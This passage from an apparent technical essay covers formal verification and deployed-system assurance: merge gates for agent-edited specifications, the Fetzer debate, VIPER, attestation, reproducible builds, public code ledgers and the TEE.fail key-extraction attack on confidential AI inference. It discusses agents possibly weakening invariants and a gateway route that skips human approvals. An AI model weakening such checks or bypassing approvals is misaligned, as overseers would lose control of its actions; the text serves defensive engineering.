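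The program can't determine whether a new wording weakens a promise, so it treats any rewording as a possible breach if another component relies on the text. In the game, an agent shortened one specification from 55 lines to 50 without removing any operation, and the program still flagged the change as breaking. This approach is safe but produces false alarms.

A stricter rule for the gateway could combine these ideas with the methods used for CCF. Agents could edit the code and most of the model, but a merge would fail if a trace did not match the model, TLC found a violation, or a negative model no longer failed as expected. Only a named person could change the invariants, the bounds or the negative models. R ⊆ A is one line long, so that person would have little to read and would easily notice any attempt to weaken it.

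## What the model assumes about the deployed system

Merge rules control what enters a repository, but not what runs on the machine users depend on. Premise 5 requires that machine to run the code that conforms to the model, in an environment that behaves as the model assumes. In the late 1980s, computer scientists and a philosopher argued bitterly over whether anyone could prove this.

### Fetzer's argument

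In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that program verification rests on an ambiguity. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

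One of Fetzer's main targets was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Ten researchers, including Ardis and Basili, replied in the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that verification did not aim at an absolute guarantee of what hardware would do. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that he did not consider verification useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

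Other critics thought the gap was real but small. They argued that if a proof describes a machine down to its logic gates, the remaining doubt is whether each physical gate behaves like its mathematical counterpart, and that physical scientists accept doubts of that kind in all their work.

Barwise's September 1989 review of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, found that both sides accepted the central point that a theorem about a mathematical model of a computer can be certain, but that only evidence can show that a physical computer fits the model. They disagreed about how much this matters. Barwise thought the gap between model and reality was no worse than elsewhere in applied mathematics, and smaller than usual for the computer itself, because people build computers and understand them well. He was more worried about users and unexpected situations, which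 are far harder to model.

A reader, Richard Dudley, then pointed out that Barwise had left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's sentence about the consequences of executing a program. Barwise replied that an environment could be either a real machine or a mathematical description of one, so the missing words did not settle the matter.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter refutation of Fetzer's claim as worded. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof that a program meets it takes one step, so verification is possible. But such a specification is useless for security because it forbids nothing.

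### The VIPER microprocessor

A British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for systems whose failure could kill people. The designers described it at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, and tried to prove that each level implemented the one above. The chip's marketers promised a proof that it conformed to its specification.

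NASA commissioned a review of this claim. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) found that only the link between the top two levels had a complete formal proof. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, that proof took Avra Cohn at Cambridge six months to set up on a computer and contained more than a million inference steps. For the lower levels, the designers relied on simulation and informal argument.

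Charter Technologies, a small firm that sold VIPER tools under licence, sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The firm went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge decided what counts as a proof. Nobody had found a fault in the chip. In May 1991, a defence minister told Parliament that VIPER's design was the most rigorously tested of any microprocessor on sale (Hansard, 1991).

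Cohn had warned that even a complete proof would leave two gaps, one between the designers' intentions and the top-level specification (premise 1) and one between the description of the gates and the physical chip (part of premise 5). John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, accepted in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that nobody can strictly claim a mathematical proof of a physical device, citing Fetzer.

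The specification also assumed that no reset or error signal ever reached the chip from outside and that every memory access finished normally. The real chip stopped if memory took too long to respond, a safety feature that the top-level specification did not describe.

### Configuration

Confidential AI inference depends on many assumptions about the deployed system. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues) describes a service that lets people talk to a language model about their health. One company supplies the encrypted model, another writes the application, and a cloud provider runs both in a trusted execution environment. An engineer might prove that the service never stores a prompt or forwards it to a third party, and that the source code conforms to the formal model.

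The service could still store prompts if somebody switches on a debugging option that the model assumes is off. Hardware can help check this because it measures the configuration as well as the program when it creates the trusted environment. A user's client can then refuse to connect if the measurement is wrong. The initial measurement does not cover settings that the service downloads later, so engineers should put every security-relevant setting in the measured configuration or have the program reject unsafe values. OpenClaw's documentation also makes some of its claims conditional on correct configuration, but stating that condition does not check whether a deployment meets it.

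### Operators

Operators can undo a protection without changing the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even when a cloud provider's staff cannot log in to a machine, they can usually use administrative controls to duplicate, shut down or reconfigure it, and to change its security policies. If someone edits the key service's policy to accept any program, the service will release the model's decryption key to a malicious one. A provider can restrict these controls, but outsiders find the restrictions hard to verify. AWS had a third party examine the restrictions for its Nitro system.

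Operators also make honest mistakes. MacKenzie collected reports of computer-related accidental deaths up to the end of 1992 and estimated the total at about 1,100, give or take 1,000. Of the 1,075 deaths he could count individually, he classed 988 as resulting from problems in the interaction between people and computers, and 30 from software errors. These proportions are rough, because five airliner disasters account for 915 of the deaths and many of the causes are disputed. In a case outside that count, a British hospital gave cancer patients too little radiation for years because the staff and the software both applied the same correction, which could happen even if the software met its specification.

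Watching operators use the system can expose such misunderstandings. An engineer can also let the operator in the formal model take any action the real controls permit, instead of only the sensible ones.

### Dependencies

The application in the health service runs on an operating system and a container runtime, which starts and manages the application. The cloud provider supplies some of this software and updates it separately. An update could make the runtime copy the application's output to a log without any change to the application's source.

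The cloud provider can attest these components too, and the application's owner can reject unapproved versions. Attestation identifies a component but does not show that it behaves as the model assumes. Tests can provide some evidence that it does. For example, MongoDB generated tests from its assumptions about a storage engine.

Another protection limits the damage a faulty component can do. Russinovich presents a design in which a layer beneath the service enforces a network policy, and the hardware attests that policy along with the service. If the policy allows connections only to users, a compromised service cannot send their prompts to an attacker's server. The policy becomes part of the trusted base, but it is much shorter than the software it restricts.

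### Compilers and builds

A compiler can translate correct source into a faulty binary, for example by removing a check that it wrongly treats as unnecessary. Engineers can check for such faults by proving that the binary matches the source, as they did for seL4, or by running the same tests on the output of two compilers. Kershaw likewise recommended using different tools to check a design, because a faulty tool may not detect its own mistakes.

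Even with a correct compiler, the binary may come from the wrong source. An attacker who controls the build server can insert code, and a careless engineer can build last month's version. A reproducible build lets other people detect this:

1. The developers publish the source and the exact versions of every library and tool.
2. They remove anything that varies between builds, such as the current time.
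3. An independent person builds the program from the same source with the same tools.
4. That person computes a hash of the result, a short number that in practice identifies one file, and compares it with the hash of the official binary.

If the hashes of the two builds match, the official build server added nothing of its own. The comparison would not detect a compiler bug, because both builds would contain it.

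The check fails if the build is not reproducible or if outsiders cannot obtain the tools. The developers can instead run the build inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement identifying the source that produced each binary. Outsiders then don't have to repeat the build, but they have to trust the hardware and the build program.

### Remote attestation

A matching hash identifies a file, not the program on a distant machine. Remote attestation supplies that link:

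1. When the trusted environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program and its configuration.
2. The program creates an encryption key and asks the hardware to sign a report containing the hash and the public part of the key.
3. The hardware signs with a key unique to that processor, and the manufacturer's certificate vouches for the processor.
4. The user's client checks the signature and certificate, and compares the hash with the one it expects.
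5. If they match, the client sends the prompt over a connection that only the holder of the key can read.

The key service makes the same checks before it releases the key that decrypts the model's weights. A large model runs on an accelerator, such as a GPU, which is a separate device from the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore say that the protected boundary must extend to the accelerator, either through its own attestation or by attaching it to the processor's trusted environment.

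Let s be the source, B the build process, H the hash function and m the hash in the hardware's report. For simplicity, leave out the configuration. Reproducible builds and attestation together establish that

H(B(s)) = m

This equation does not include the formal model. If the gateway's source contains the maintenance route that skips approvals, the rebuilt binary contains it too, the hashes still match, and the attestation is valid. Showing that the source conforms to the model still requires the evidence needed for premise 3.

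The report also describes the program as it was at startup. An attacker may later exploit a memory error to take control of the program without changing the reported hash. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect the running software to be compromised more often than the hardware.

### A public ledger of deployed code

Few users can review source code, and cloud services often change every week. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues therefore propose recording all the code of confidential services in a public ledger, like the one that Russinovich, a co-author, presents for Microsoft's services. It works as follows:

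1. The developers sign a claim that contains the binary's hash and can also identify the source version and build tools.
2. The ledger service checks the claim against its rules, adds it to the ledger and returns a signed receipt.
3. The cloud provider starts the binary, and the hardware attests its hash.
4. The user's client checks that the attested hash is the one in the claim, and that the receipt is valid for that claim.
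5. An auditor can later find the claim, obtain the source, rebuild the binary and compare the hashes.

A receipt is short because the ledger combines its entries in a tree of hashes. With four claims whose hashes are h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, the ledger signs the root:

H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The receipt for the third claim needs only h₄, H(h₁, h₂) and the signed root. The client computes h₃ from the claim, combines it with h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and checks that the result equals the root. Each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the receipt, so a receipt from a ledger with a million claims needs about 20.

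The ledger is most useful against an attack on one person. Suppose a government forces the developers to send a journalist's prompts to a special version of the service that copies the prompts. The developers can sign this version, and the hardware will attest it correctly. But if the journalist's client software requires a ledger receipt, this version must appear in the public ledger, where an auditor may find it. The prompts may have leaked by then, so the ledger works mainly as a deterrent, and only if somebody audits it.

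A valid receipt can also belong to an old version with a known flaw. A fix protects users only once the fixed program is running. In 1991, a missile defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 people in Saudi Arabia, and MacKenzie lists the late arrival of corrected software among the causes. The ledger service can issue fresh receipts to confirm that a claim is still the latest for its service. If clients require one issued in the past day, a cloud provider can keep serving an outdated version for at most about a day.

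Claims can record more than hashes. The ledger's rules could require evidence that a particular tool analysed the code, so a team could register the formal model's version and the trace validation results with each binary. An auditor could then see whether the evidence for premise 3 concerns the running program, although recording that evidence in the ledger would not make it any stronger.

### Hardware and TEE.fail

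All of this assumes that the hardware keeps its signing keys secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could break this assumption. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attack. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and used what they observed to recover attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD hardware. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up.

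An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report for any program. The researchers ran an unprotected front end for a language model that still passed the attestation checks, including Nvidia's for confidential computing. They passed Nvidia's check by presenting another computer's GPU attestation as their own. A user would have seen valid evidence for a service whose data the operator could read.

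Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report the same position from AMD. Server processors rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many customers use trusted hardware so that they do not have to trust the operator. This conflict is sharpest for dangerous AI models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that requires protection against physical attacks for its two highest security levels for model weights.

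According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update. After the disclosure, some services began checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. These measures make it harder for a stranger to join with a machine at home, but they do not stop someone with access to an approved machine.

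Proofs of processor designs have improved since VIPER. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes a proof that a small processor, CHERIoT-Ibex, performs the same memory operations as its specification for any stream of instructions. Engineers have adapted the proof to Ibex, the main processor core in a security chip design called OpenTitan. Such a proof covers the design but not a device that someone later attaches to the finished machine.

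### Stating, monitoring or modelling an assumption

An engineer can deal with an assumption in several ways. Take the gateway's assumption that approvals stay switched on. The cheapest option is to write it into the claim:

□approvals ⇒ □(R ⊆ A)

If approvals are always on, every command that has run was approved. Stating this condition takes one line, and the owner then knows what to check, but the statement is not evidence that the setting is correct.

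Monitoring provides such evidence while the system runs. The gateway could record the setting with every command and raise an alarm if the setting changes. Somebody has to maintain the monitor and respond to its alarms, and an attacker may alter its record, as with any production log. A monitor that stops the system can prevent more harm but reduces availability. One version of VIPER ran in pairs that halted if their results differed. This required a second processor and could not detect a design fault that both processors shared.

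The most demanding option is to let the assumption fail inside the model. The engineer adds a step for switching approvals off and changes Run to match:

```
SwitchOff ==
  /\ approvals
  /\ approvals' = FALSE
  /\ UNCHANGED <<P, A, R>>

Run(c) ==
  /\ c \in P
  /\ approvals => c \in A
  /\ R' = R \cup {c}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<P, A, approvals>>
```

With approvals on at the start, TLC finds a violation of R ⊆ A in three steps: a request, SwitchOff and a run. With two commands, the model has 41 reachable states instead of 16. The larger burden is that the engineer must now change the design. For example, the gateway could be given a key that it needs to run commands and loses whenever its measured configuration changes. The invariant then holds even if an operator switches approvals off, but it depends on the key service and the hardware measurement.

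Brock and Hunt describe a real case of this choice. The specification of another processor, the FM8502, treated resets and memory responses as unpredictable inputs, so its designers could prove that it worked correctly however long memory took to respond. VIPER's designers knew that their specification lacked this, but adding it would have required modeling time and unpredictable inputs, which they did not feel confident enough to attempt.

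Some attacker actions have no good software fix. If the formal model of the health service lets an attacker forge attestation reports, TLC will find a run in which the key service gives the AI model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. Requiring an approved processor rules out that run only if the attacker cannot tamper with such a processor, so users must trust whoever guards the data centre.
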